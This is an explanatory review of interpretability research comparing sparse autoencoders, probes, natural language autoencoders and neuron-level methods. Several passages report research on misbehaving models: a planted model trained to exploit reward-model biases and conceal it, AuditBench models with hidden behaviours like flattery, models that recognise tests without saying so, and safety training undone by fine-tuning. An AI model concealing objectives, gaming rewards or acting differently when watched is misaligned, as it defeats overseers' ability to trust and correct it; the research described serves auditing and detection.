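Many changes in research direction go unannounced. One commenter, who had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved safety problems because of doubts about it, thanked Nanda for the post and added, "Most people pivot quietly." Researchers also take their agendas with them when they change employers. In 2023 Cammarata and Dan Mossing worked on an OpenAI project that used language models to explain neurons. By 2026 Cammarata was studying neurons at Goodfire, and Mossing was at Anthropic, helping to build the system that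 puts activations into words.

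## Experiments that compared methods and redirected effort

Researchers who explain why they lost confidence in sparse autoencoders (SAEs) tend to cite the same few experiments, most of them from 2025. The best known is by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues and accompanied Google DeepMind's announcement in March 2025. The team reasoned that if SAEs were eventually going to transform interpretability, they should already make some practical task easier, so it chose a task where it expected SAEs to have an advantage.

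### Detecting harmful intent

The task was to detect from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, whether a user wanted help with something harmful. Harmful requests came from the HarmBench dataset and harmless ones from Alpaca. To make the task harder, the researchers added jailbreaks (text designed to get a model to ignore its safety training) to some harmful requests and reworded others to make them innocent, for example by asking only how many words the request contained. The probes were trained on 4,046 examples. The main test used 3,850 examples from other datasets, with jailbreaks and innocent rewordings absent from the training data.

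A linear probe on raw activations has thousands of adjustable weights, so it can latch on to accidental differences between the two training collections. Smith and colleagues expected a probe restricted to a few SAE features to avoid this. If the dictionary had entries for danger and violence, a simple combination of them ought to recognise a harmful request however the user disguised it. They scored the probes by

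$$\text{AUROC} = P(\text{a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one})$$

which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. No single SAE feature could fit the training data. A probe using about 20 features fit it and also did well on new examples of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar data, where SAEs were supposed to help. Training the SAEs further on chat transcripts closed only about half the gap.

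Part of the problem was that the SAEs lost relevant information. A linear probe fitted to the SAE's reconstruction of the activations scored lower on the unfamiliar data than one fitted to the activations themselves, by 0.048 with the original SAEs and 0.039 with the retrained ones. Another possible explanation is that harmful intent is not a simple combination of the concepts the model uses, in which case even a perfect dictionary would fail this test. The accidental differences may also have dictionary entries of their own, which a sparse probe can pick up as easily as the right ones.

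SAEs did worse than the linear probe on this test, but they also helped the researchers find flaws in its data. In an early version, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only Alpaca, a source of harmless prompts, contained questions, while all the harmful examples were instructions. The researchers removed this and similar differences, which presumably improved the linear probe as well.

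Smith and colleagues called the result disheartening but said they wouldn't have changed direction because of it alone. They were persuaded because other groups had found similar failures at the same time in probing, steering, and making a model forget dangerous knowledge. The clearest successes they knew of were rather niche, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for searching text).

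### The same question on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported the broadest of those parallel results in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to recognising when one sentence implies another. They ran these mainly on Gemma-2-9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B.

The researchers simulated a practitioner who tries five ordinary kinds of classifier, including logistic regression and a small neural network, on validation data and keeps the best. They then added SAE probes to the options and checked whether the practitioner's score on fresh test data went up. Choosing on validation data is important because anyone who tries enough SAEs on the test data will find one that wins by luck.

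With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score went down slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then tried conditions in which ready-made concepts ought to be more valuable:

- very little training data, down to two examples
- unbalanced classes, with as few as 5 percent of the examples in one of them
- wrong labels, with up to half of them corrupted
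- test data that differed from the training data, for example because it was in another language

In the last two conditions, the validation data would have misled a practitioner, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. SAE probes did better on some datasets but gave no consistent advantage under any of these conditions.

Kantamneni and Engels first wrote up the project in a much more hopeful post titled "SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!" They later changed the title because better baselines had removed most of the advantages they reported. For instance, SAE probes improved when they pooled features from the whole text instead of using only the last token. But most of that advantage disappeared once the researchers gave logistic regression an attention mechanism so that it could use the whole text too. The improvement had come from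 using more of the text, with little contribution from sparse features.

Without a strong simple baseline, an experiment can show that a method works, but not that its complicated part is what makes it work. The resources each method needs also matter. Fitting a linear probe takes some labelled examples and a brief calculation, while training an SAE takes hundreds of millions of tokens, so the probe is preferable when the two perform equally well. The training requirement matters less when somebody has already published an SAE for the model, as Google had for Gemma.

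Kantamneni and Engels also concluded that reconstruction error, which researchers at DeepMind and elsewhere had worked to reduce in 2024, may be a poor guide to how useful an SAE is.

Goodfire has objected that such evaluations mostly use well-defined tasks with good labels and little change between training and test data, and so may underestimate SAEs in realistic conditions. This applies to many benchmarks but not to these two experiments, since Smith and colleagues built their main test around unfamiliar data, and Kantamneni and colleagues deliberately corrupted labels and shifted the test data.

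### Steering, where probes also do badly

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for steering as well as detection on two sizes of Gemma 2. For each layer, it took 500 concepts from the published labels of SAE features, so the SAEs had, at least nominally, a feature for every concept. A language model wrote examples with and without each concept. The supervised methods trained on 144 examples per concept.

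In the detection task, a method had to recognise passages containing the concept, and some of the others used a related word in a different sense. In the steering task, it had to make the model work the concept into its answer to an unrelated instruction. A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept ($c$), for relevance to the instruction ($r$) and for fluency ($f$), and the overall score was the harmonic mean:

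$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/r + 1/f}$$

A zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero, so a method can't win by turning every answer into gibberish about the Golden Gate Bridge. These are the average results for the most relevant methods:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
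| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE, feature chosen using the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |
| SAE, feature chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA (a cheap form of fine-tuning) | – | 0.615 |

The SAE's usually quoted detection score, 0.695, comes from picking features by their automatic labels. When the researcher instead uses the labelled examples to pick the feature, the same SAE scores 0.917, which closes about nine-tenths of the gap to the best method. So most of the failure at detection came from bad labels. Wu and colleagues partly acknowledge this, noting that the automatic labels tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts. Counting words also scored 0.914, which suggests that many of the concepts were recognisable from vocabulary alone. This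 test is therefore much easier than detecting disguised harmful intent.

The steering results are harder to explain away, because choosing the SAE feature with labelled examples didn't improve them. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but one of the worst for steering, where it ranked below the SAEs, so *AxBench* doesn't show that probes are better than SAEs in general.

In *AxBench*, prompting easily beat every other steering method, though the task suits prompting because developers train chat models to follow requests such as writing a poem about baseball. Steering is more interesting when asking won't work, as when Anthropic's researchers wanted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to stop recognising tests, but *AxBench* provides little evidence about such cases.

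In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offered a partial rebuttal in *Steering LLMs?*, which replaced the automatic labels with tags that people had given their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. For each SAE feature in Gemma-2-9B, they found the tag that best matched the posts that activated it, and they kept the 50 best matches per forum. Steering with these features worked about as well as LoRA did in *AxBench*, but worse overall than prompting. The gap to prompting mostly closed when they scored only how well the answer included the concept.

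This shows that SAE features can steer better than the 2025 scores implied. But Jørgensen and Hansen started with the features and kept those that best matched a tag, so an SAE may still lack a good feature for the concept you need. Their method also uses labelled data, and SAEs were attractive partly because they didn't need labels. They describe steering as a kind of controlled damage to the model and recommend it for research more than for products. If a feature labelled "baseball" makes the model write about baseball, the label is probably right, which is useful to know even when a prompt would produce better writing.

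### SAEs on random numbers

The experiments so far tested whether SAEs are useful, but others tested whether the scores researchers had been using to judge SAEs are meaningful. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the Pythia models, which are open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They also trained SAEs on copies of these models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A random network has learned nothing, so an SAE trained on it can't find learned concepts.

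They then had a language model write an explanation of each feature and tested the explanation on new text. In many settings, particularly with the larger models, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones. As a check, they replaced each token's input with fresh noise every time the token appeared, and the scores fell to about chance. The scores therefore reflect something, but much of it may be structure in the text that even a random network preserves.

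However, the features from trained networks were better. They became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, while those from random networks mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens at every layer. The standard scores did not reflect this difference, which is strong evidence against the scores and weaker evidence against SAEs.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised part of the SAE instead. One version fixed the dictionary's directions at random values, and another fixed the patterns that determine when each feature is active. On Gemma-2-2B, their baselines scored close to ordinary SAEs in how well a language model could explain the features (0.87 against 0.90), in detecting concepts with a few features (0.69 against 0.72), and in making targeted edits to the model's knowledge (0.73 against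 0.72). The most lenient baseline still allows some learning. Each direction can move as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stays at 0.8 or more, so it can reach a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature at right angles to that starting point.

Their other experiment avoids that complication because they knew the true features. They built artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and gave the SAEs exactly 3,200 dictionary entries. In the realistic version, where some features are much more common than others, all four types of SAE explained 71 percent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent, while another design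 recovered three of the 3,200. So an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well and still miss nearly all of the underlying features, though how often this happens depends heavily on the design.

Paulo and Belrose reported that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features, which Korznikov and colleagues cite as evidence that SAEs are sensitive to random initialization. If two runs on the same model produce different dictionaries, neither can be the complete list of the model's concepts, and a feature missing from one might have appeared in another. This is a problem for anyone who hoped to certify a model as safe by reading through its features, but less of one for someone who only wants a few suggestions about where to look.

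### Known and unknown concepts

Many defenders of SAEs now recommend them as a source of suggestions because SAEs, unlike probes, may find something that nobody thought to label. Smith and colleagues accepted a version of this argument even as they moved away from SAEs. They were especially hopeful about using SAEs to investigate mysterious failures and pointed to Anthropic's 2025 auditing game.

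The teams in that game had to find an objective that Marks and colleagues had planted in a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who reused the model in 2026, describe it as a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that was first trained on made-up documents about an Oxford study. The fictional study lists 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Some are harmless, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate, and others are harmful, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases and conceal this. To win, an auditor has to discover that the model knows its odd habits exploit errors in the scoring, not just find the habits.

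The teams' success depended heavily on having the model's training data, even though the task seems ideal for SAEs because nobody would train a probe for "exploits a fictional Oxford study". When Bricken and colleagues later replaced the human teams with AI agents, the agents could succeed with an SAE trained on data that included the made-up documents but failed with one trained without them. The SAE may have been a roundabout way to search the training data for those documents.

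Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then gave new agents an SAE trained only on general text. It did not reliably raise the agents' success rate in any configuration. The SAE had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connects them. The researchers were testing their own rival method, so they had less reason to make the SAE perform well, although they trained it at a layer where an earlier team had found the relevant feature.

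A replication by Anthropic on a Llama model is slightly more encouraging. Simple methods that use only the model's outputs failed to reveal the hidden objective, but an SAE feature related to reinforcement learning was active when the model exploited the biases. A relevant feature is easier to notice among thousands when you already know the hidden objective. The researchers didn't run an auditing game with this model, so they couldn't say whether the feature would have led an auditor to the answer.

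Finding the question marks in the harmful-intent data is probably the best small example in favour of SAEs. Smith and colleagues doubted that they would have noticed the problem using only linear probes. But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in their own datasets both with SAEs and with a much simpler method. They ran an ordinary probe over a large body of text and read the passages it scored highest.

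Several groups have found, on quite different tasks, that SAEs are usually worse than probes at detecting known concepts. The evidence that SAEs are better for discovering unknown ones is weaker. They can reveal things that nobody was looking for, but few careful studies compare them with simple alternatives for discovery, and in those studies SAEs don't clearly outperform the alternatives. In the experiments on artificial data, SAEs mostly recovered common features, so they may miss a hidden objective, which is likely to be rare.

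One planted objective is also a very small sample. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 models with hidden behaviours of 14 kinds, such as flattering the user or opposing the regulation of AI. Automated auditors can repeat the exercise any number of times, whereas a human team can't repeat it after finding the answer. A researcher could use a collection like this to test whether SAEs help with some kinds of hidden behaviour and not others.

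### Activations turned into text

The rival method that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues were testing is the natural language autoencoder, or NLA. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents it as a remedy for the fact that the output of an SAE is itself hard to interpret. An SAE compresses an activation into a short list of features, and an NLA compresses it into a few paragraphs of English. One language model, the verbaliser $V$, writes a description of the activation $h$. Another, the reconstructor $R$, sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training reduces the error

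$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2$$

This formula does not require the text to make sense to a person. To get readable descriptions, the researchers first trained both models on Claude's summaries of text. When they skipped this step, some verbalisers produced garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. The NLAs explained about 30 to 40 percent of the variance in the activations at first and 60 to 80 percent by the end.

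The descriptions that NLAs produce often contain false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one NLA's description included a chronicle that the passage never mentions. General themes were right more often than specific claims, and claims that appeared at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore looked for repeated themes and checked them by other means. This approach helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had early on treated the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers then looked for a cause and found training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not.

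They also checked whether the descriptions correspond to anything that affects behaviour. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", they edited the description to mention a mouse instead, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. The model changed its rhyme accordingly about half the time.

In the auditing game, agents with an NLA sometimes found the cause of the model's behaviour without access to its training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. According to the website Noqta, they succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time, compared with under 3 percent for the baselines.

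Other details of the experiment limit how far the NLA's win generalizes. The NLA began as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had already learned the contents of the made-up documents, although its further training didn't include them. At a later layer, the output of an NLA mentioned individual biases but not the idea behind them. Agents that could search the text used in the first stage of training often found the fake study almost immediately, and for them the NLA was mostly a distraction. An auditor inside a company might do better with text search, whereas an outside auditor, who seldom sees the training data, has more reason to use an NLA.

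The most widely reported result concerns models that recognise a test without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response and counted the response if any description showed awareness of being in a test. More than 5 percent of responses met this threshold on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test. The rates moved in the expected direction when the researchers made the prompts more realistic or steered the model towards suspicion. They warn that the rates only allow comparisons between conditions, because counting a response on the basis of one token out of 50 is an arbitrary rule. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the work, criticises Anthropic's announcement for leaving out three structural problems that the paper acknowledges.

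The researchers tried using a trained NLA as the starting point for an activation oracle, a model that answers specific questions about activations. This worked better than starting from an ordinary copy of Opus 4.6. But first training the model to reproduce the text just before an activation, which takes less compute, often worked about as well as starting from the NLA.

### The Jacobian lens

Two months after the NLA paper, Anthropic published a method that doesn't need a second language model to do the reading. An older technique, the logit lens, takes the activations at a middle layer and applies the step that normally converts the last layer's activations into scores for the next word. This assumes that the model represents things in the same way at every layer. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the researchers introduced the Jacobian lens,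 which adds a correction. Leaving out some details, it computes

$$\text{word scores} = W \bar{J}_\ell h_\ell$$

where $W$ is the usual conversion into words and $\bar{J}_\ell$ describes how, on average, a small change at layer $\ell$ alters the later activations that determine the output. A high score means that the present activity makes the model more likely to use that word at some point later on. As Anthropic explains it, this reveals what the model could talk about if asked, which may differ from what it is about to write. The researcher gets a list of words for each layer and can watch the list change as the model works on a problem.

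The averaging is also a weakness, because some positions in the text contribute very noisy estimates. Anthropic's improved version, described in October, sorts the activations into clusters, computes a separate correction for each, and learns how much weight to give them. In practice it mostly discards the clusters that produce poor readings. In Anthropic's tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens or another modification, the R-lens.

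Those tests compare lenses with one another, so they help someone choose a lens but are little help in deciding between lenses and probes. Even with better averaging, the method would find only ideas that correspond to words in the model's vocabulary, and it would show which ideas are present but not how the model computed them. It may therefore replace some work on SAEs, but it is a poor substitute for work on circuits.

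### Neurons as the baseline

All of these tools add something to the network to read it. In Goodfire's November 2026 work, Tigges and colleagues tested whether researchers could have used the network's own neurons all along. They studied the MLP neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open Chinese model, and looked for three problems that could make neurons unusable.

The researchers first tested whether the important information is spread thinly over a great many neurons. They switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations each time the model ran, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. Next, they examined whether each neuron has too many unrelated functions to study. They traced what drives each neuron and how later parts of the model use its output, and found that most neurons have a single function or one that far outweighs the rest. Finally, they tested whether a neuron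 can be described well enough to predict its behavior. AI agents wrote short descriptions, and a judge model used them to predict with 95 percent accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage. When the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced it with a simulation based on its description, they recovered 73 percent of the performance that such a simulation could restore.

The 95 percent figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the comparison was with random text. A passage about Colorado is easier to tell from random text than from a passage about Utah. The descriptions are also most precise when a neuron responds strongly. Tigges and colleagues argue that this matters little because strong responses account for most of a neuron's effect, and the experiment with the weak activations supports them. They also accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

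Cammarata argues more broadly that researchers misread superposition. He starts with the circuit that introduced the idea, in which an image classifier's car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata reports that no later neurons read that combination back out, which they would have to do if it were a way of storing the car feature. He also retrained the classifier with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of interpretable neurons in the last layer rose from almost zero to between 99 and 100 percent. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader categories, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, whereas superposition predicts that they would mix unrelated things together.

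For language models, he estimates that about 90 percent of the neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function in each direction (a neuron can respond positively or negatively), another 7 percent have two related functions, and researchers don't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent. His 2023 OpenAI project found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable. He thinks many apparent mixtures develop from a single idea. He watched a neuron that detected the letters "iy" come to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy", so the finished neuron might seem arbitrary to anyone who hadn't seen it develop.

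These judgments may be too generous, because almost any two things can be connected with enough ingenuity. Cammarata admits that his percentages depend on what he counts as one job and how many weak responses he includes. The predictions by Tigges and colleagues are a better safeguard, because a far-fetched description shouldn't let a judge predict new responses.

Earlier comparisons between neurons and SAEs gave mixed results. Jørgensen and Hansen cite a study by Fereidouni and colleagues that found SAE features more specific to single concepts than neurons. Kantamneni and colleagues cite one by Chaudhary and Geiger in which neurons were better than SAE features at separating facts about geography. Direct replies to Goodfire's work have been slow to appear, apart from doubts on the forums about whether it applies to the leading companies' models.

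Goodfire studied the neurons inside MLPs, but many SAEs work on the residual stream, which has no neurons. Even if all of a model's MLP neurons were readable, its residual stream could still be in superposition, with more features than dimensions. If Goodfire is right, people who train SAEs or transcoders on MLPs have the most reason to change their plans, because they now have to beat a baseline that needs no extra training.

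### From a lost comparison to a change of direction

These experiments changed what people worked on. *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, a blog post by an interpretability researcher, identifies DeepMind's announcement as the turning point, after which colleagues took it for granted that SAEs didn't work. The post calls this an overcorrection. It also says that Lee Sharkey's group left SAEs for parameter decomposition because of theoretical doubts about how transformers represent concepts, rather than in response to a benchmark.

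A comparison most directly justifies a choice of tool. A linear probe is the better choice for detecting harmful requests to Gemma, and prompting is the better choice for getting Gemma to mention baseball. Deciding that fewer people should work on SAEs also requires knowing whether the tasks where SAEs do worse are the ones that matter, whether SAEs' flaws can be fixed, and what the same people would achieve working on something else. Smith and colleagues wrote that it was extremely hard to tell fundamental problems from fixable ones, and they still wanted some people to study what holds SAEs back.

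They justified moving on by pointing to the overall pattern of results. If SAEs were a great advance, they argued, it shouldn't be so hard to find convincing tasks on which SAEs beat simple methods. That is a good argument against expecting a breakthrough soon, which is how the field had justified its large investment. It is a weaker argument about how many people should keep working on SAEs, particularly since most of the tasks involved concepts that somebody had already named.

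A tool's current performance is a poor guide to how much another researcher could improve it. The linear probe scored 0.999 on the harmful-intent test, which leaves almost no room for improvement, so a team that moved ten people from SAEs to that problem would waste nearly all of their effort. In *AxBench*, choosing features with labelled examples raised the SAE's detection score from 0.695 to 0.917. One or two people working on better labels might have accomplished more than another dozen fitting probes, even though probes outperformed the SAE.

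## Surveys and lists of neglected problems

Some researchers have stated where they would like more people to work, in lists of open problems and in one expert survey. Few of these sources address neglect directly, so each author's purpose matters when interpreting them.

The oldest list, *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which Neel Nanda posted in 2022, is a series of small projects meant for beginners. Nanda sorted them under headings that include toy language models, circuits "in the wild", algorithmic problems, superposition and training dynamics. A public spreadsheet, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, lists each problem with a number and a difficulty grade, and has columns for existing work and for anyone currently working on it. At the start of the instalment on training dynamics, *200 COP in MI*, Nanda discloses that he was involved in much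 of the research he links to, and asks readers to treat the series as his personal opinion and to look for other views.

The 2025 review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues), which has the same title as the spreadsheet, pooled the views of 29 authors from companies, universities and non-profits. Contributors drafted and edited various sections, and Lee Sharkey, then at Apollo Research, managed the project and reconciled their perspectives where necessary. Schmidt Sciences funded the work. The authors don't seem to have voted, and they warn that the result doesn't necessarily reflect any one person's view. A problem's inclusion therefore shows that at least one author thought it worth discussing, but not how many of the 29 agreed.

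The review has three parts. The first and longest covers methods and foundations. It divides reverse engineering into three steps: breaking the network into parts, describing what each part does, and checking the description. It then covers the opposite approach, which starts with a human concept and uses a probe to look for it in the network. Circuit discovery and automation come next. The second part covers uses, from monitoring and control to extracting scientific knowledge that a model has learned but people don't have. The third covers governance and philosophy.

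In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a list of research areas to accompany its pragmatic manifesto. The team started from ways interpretability might help the arrival of AGI go well and worked back to the research each would need. It also included some areas that seemed useful for several reasons, even without a single definite plan for using the results.

The survey is the only source that used numbers. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers on behalf of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and 53 of them responded between December 2024 and March 2025. The respondents chose the fields they knew and rated topics within them, from a list of 105, by how far they agreed with two statements. One was that solving the problem would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than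 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The other was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The final score was

$$\text{promise} = \text{mean importance} \times \text{mean tractability}$$

with each rating on a scale from 1 to 5. O'Brien and colleagues didn't ask how many people already worked on a topic, so a crowded one could still come first.

### Two problems from 2022

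Problem 1.1 in Nanda's spreadsheet, under "Understanding neurons", is about how far someone can get in reverse-engineering neurons in a toy language model. Within a year many researchers were working on a different question. *Towards Monosemanticity*, from Anthropic, studied a one-layer model but used an SAE to analyze features instead of neurons. In July 2024 Nanda added a note to the introduction of *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* saying that he no longer recommended it as a reliable source of problems. As an example of what it lacked, he gave SAEs, which he called one of the more interesting areas at the time.

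Eight months later his own team gave SAEs lower priority, and in November 2026 Goodfire's researchers went back to neurons. A student who kept working on problem 1.1 would have looked out of date in 2024 but well placed in 2026. The problem is still unsolved, because Goodfire's short descriptions of when a neuron responds fall far short of a full account of what the neuron computes.

Problem 5.16, in *Analysing Training Dynamics*, concerns how a model's performance on its original training data changes during fine-tuning. Measuring that change hardly needs interpretability, since one can run the model before and after fine-tuning and compare the errors. The more interesting question is whether fine-tuning builds new mechanisms or adjusts the old ones.

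By January 2025, Sharkey and colleagues could cite several partial answers. Prakash and colleagues had found that fine-tuning improved abilities mainly by strengthening existing circuits. Two other groups, led by Jain and by Lee, had found that fine-tuning can hide an ability that simple changes to the model then restore. If so, training a model to refuse harmful requests may be easy to undo, and experiments with further fine-tuning and with edits to activations have confirmed this.

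At the end of that year, Google DeepMind's list included the subject under the name model diffing, with the new purpose of showing safety researchers what their technique had done to a model. In one study the team supervised, researchers compared models before and after training in step-by-step reasoning. The differences were concentrated in a few behaviors, such as going back to correct a mistake. The original models could do these things when forced to begin with a word like "wait", but they did not reliably do them at the right times.

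Researchers lost interest in one problem and later returned to it, while the other grew into a subproblem with its own name. Little of the later work answers either problem as Nanda worded it. The spreadsheet's column for existing work would miss most of this history unless someone kept deciding which new papers still counted as work on the original problems.

### The experts' ranking

O'Brien and colleagues set aside 29 topics that had fewer than three ratings on either question. Of the 76 that remained, ten have something to do with interpretability:

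- 12th: how language models reason, and the limits of that reasoning (promise score 17.5)
- 13th: validating and applying interpretability methods (17.5)
- 27th: changing pretraining to make models easier to interpret (15.2)
- 28th: understanding how fine-tuning changes a model (15.0)
- 29th: transparency, which includes documentation and auditing (15.0)
- 39th: eliciting latent knowledge, or finding out what a model knows but doesn't say (13.8)
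- 40th: explainability (13.7)
- 50th: developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms in training (12.3)
- 55th: interpretability foundations (11.6)
- 60th: feature and circuit analysis (10.9)

The topic ranked 60th covers features, circuits and steering. By Arb Research's midpoints, the matching entries account for about 43 percent of the people in interpretability. The experts thus gave their lowest interpretability score to the work that occupies the most researchers, as one would expect if that work were overcrowded.

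Respondents disagreed about the importance of feature and circuit analysis, so its 60th place does not reflect a consensus against it. Seven people rated its importance, with a mean of 3.43 and a variance of 2.95, the second-largest variance among the survey's importance and tractability ratings. Only two sets of seven whole-number ratings fit those figures. Either four people agreed that the topic was important and three disagreed, or five agreed and two disagreed strongly. Nobody chose the neutral option.

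Some of the high ranks also depend on very few responses. Only three people rated the importance of understanding how models reason, and all three gave it a 5. If one more respondent had chosen the neutral option, its score would have fallen to 15.75 and its rank from 12th to 21st. The result for validation is more reliable, since it had eight ratings of importance and seven of tractability and was among the five topics on which respondents agreed most. The validation result is probably the survey's most useful finding about interpretability.

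### Checking explanations

Sharkey and colleagues reached much the same conclusion without a survey. They write that interpretability researchers have too often treated hypotheses as conclusions, and describe increasingly demanding ways to test a hypothesis. A researcher can check whether an explanation predicts when a component will be active or predicts unusual failures. A harder test is to build a replacement part by hand from the explanation and see whether the network still works. An even harder test is to use the explanation for a practical task and beat methods that involve no interpretation.

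Circuits do particularly poorly on such tests. Miller and colleagues, whose 2024 work the review cites, found that a circuit's performance varies widely between examples of the same task. A circuit can match the network well on average and still poorly describe what the network does with any one sentence. They also found that scores for faithfulness, or how closely a circuit reproduces the whole network's behaviour, depend on details of how the researcher swaps activations, so two teams could score the same circuit differently.

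Progress looks better than it is because researchers usually pick tasks that are easy to define and study. Sharkey and colleagues report that attempts on arbitrary tasks have gone less well. They would also like the field to settle on a few shared models, as biologists did with the fruit fly, so that groups can check each other's results. An ideal model would need little compute to run, and would have open training data and several copies trained from different random starting points.

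According to a 2023 Alignment Forum critique by a co-author of the survey *Toward Transparent AI*, forming hypotheses is the harder part of interpreting a network. To explain a network as an algorithm, someone has to write a program that matches it, and computer scientists have long known that generating programs automatically is very difficult beyond small cases. This difficulty doesn't arise for most published circuits because a person could easily write the program by hand.

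The critique also warns against pruning a network until only a working piece remains. Ramanujan and colleagues showed in 2020 that deleting weights from a random network, without training any of them, can leave a piece that performs a task. A piece that works alone may not do the same job inside the full network. When a commenter asked why such a piece shouldn't generalise, the author conceded that it might, but maintained that it could still behave differently in the full network.

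Researchers have done a lot of work on validation since these complaints appeared. Many of the comparisons that turned researchers away from SAEs were validation studies, including *AxBench* and the tests on random networks and randomised dictionaries. Most of this work checks SAEs, and less of it checks circuits. The field still has no agreed standard that an explanation must meet before people rely on it.

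### Reasoning that runs over thousands of tokens

Google DeepMind's team says the interpretability of models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering is "extremely neglected" and that the field is "dropping the ball". Most interpretability tools explain how a network produces a single token. A model with 50 layers can carry out about 100 sequential steps when producing one token, but about 100,000 over a chain of 1,000 tokens, so it can run far more complicated algorithms than those tools were designed to find.

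The team illustrates this with a maths problem. The model spends 50 sentences on a wrong approach, writes "Wait", checks its work, tries another approach for 40 sentences and gets the answer. It then checks the answer and repeats it. Tracing the circuit behind the final answer would probably show only that the model copied it from a few lines earlier. The hard part may have been noticing the mistake, thinking of the new approach or carrying it out.

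Experiments on the chain of thought are also difficult. If a researcher edits one thought and keeps the rest, the result is a chain the model would never have written. If the model instead continues from the edit, it may solve the problem in a completely different way, leaving little to compare. The model also picks each token partly at random, and gradient-based methods can't pass through a random choice.

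Researchers working with the team have made a start. In *Thought anchors* they treat each sentence as a step that depends on earlier ones, and intervene on sentences to find the connections. *Thought branches* keeps the beginning of a chain and has the model write the rest many times. The importance of a sentence $s$ is then roughly

$$I(s) = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{text up to and including } s) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{text before } s)$$

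The team gives the example of 100 continuations from each point. With that many, a difference of less than about 14 percentage points could easily be chance if the model succeeds about half the time. The maths example has 116 sentences, so testing them all would take nearly 12,000 continuations. That is practical for one puzzling answer, but not for monitoring every conversation.

The experts' three top marks support the team's view that the area is important, as does Sharkey and colleagues' earlier point that abilities often span many steps while most research covers one. The area's size is harder to establish because none of Arb Research's 14 interpretability entries is for reasoning models, and nobody has published a headcount for Anthropic's investigations of misbehaving agents.

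These methods may soon cover less of models' reasoning. Anthropic's newer models write out less of it, and resampling sentences misses any step that isn't written. DeepMind's team expected a similar problem with models that reason in vectors instead of words. It gives high priority to finding replacements for reading the text, but doubts that much useful work is possible yet, since nobody knows which of today's experimental designs for such models will resemble the eventual ones. If more researchers could do little about vector reasoning for now, it may not be neglected, even if it is important and few people work on it.

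### Topics without an agreed importance

Whether a subject is neglected can depend on whose work is counted. The main complaint in the 2023 critique was that safety researchers read mostly one another. Of the 21 subsections in *Toward Transparent AI*, one was about circuits, and only four relied substantially on work from the safety community. The critique's best example was superposition. Machine-learning researchers had been writing about "entangled" representations since 2012, and Arora and colleagues had used "polysemous" and "superposition" to describe word meanings in 2016. The best-known papers on circuits adopted similar terms but engaged very little with the research on entanglement.

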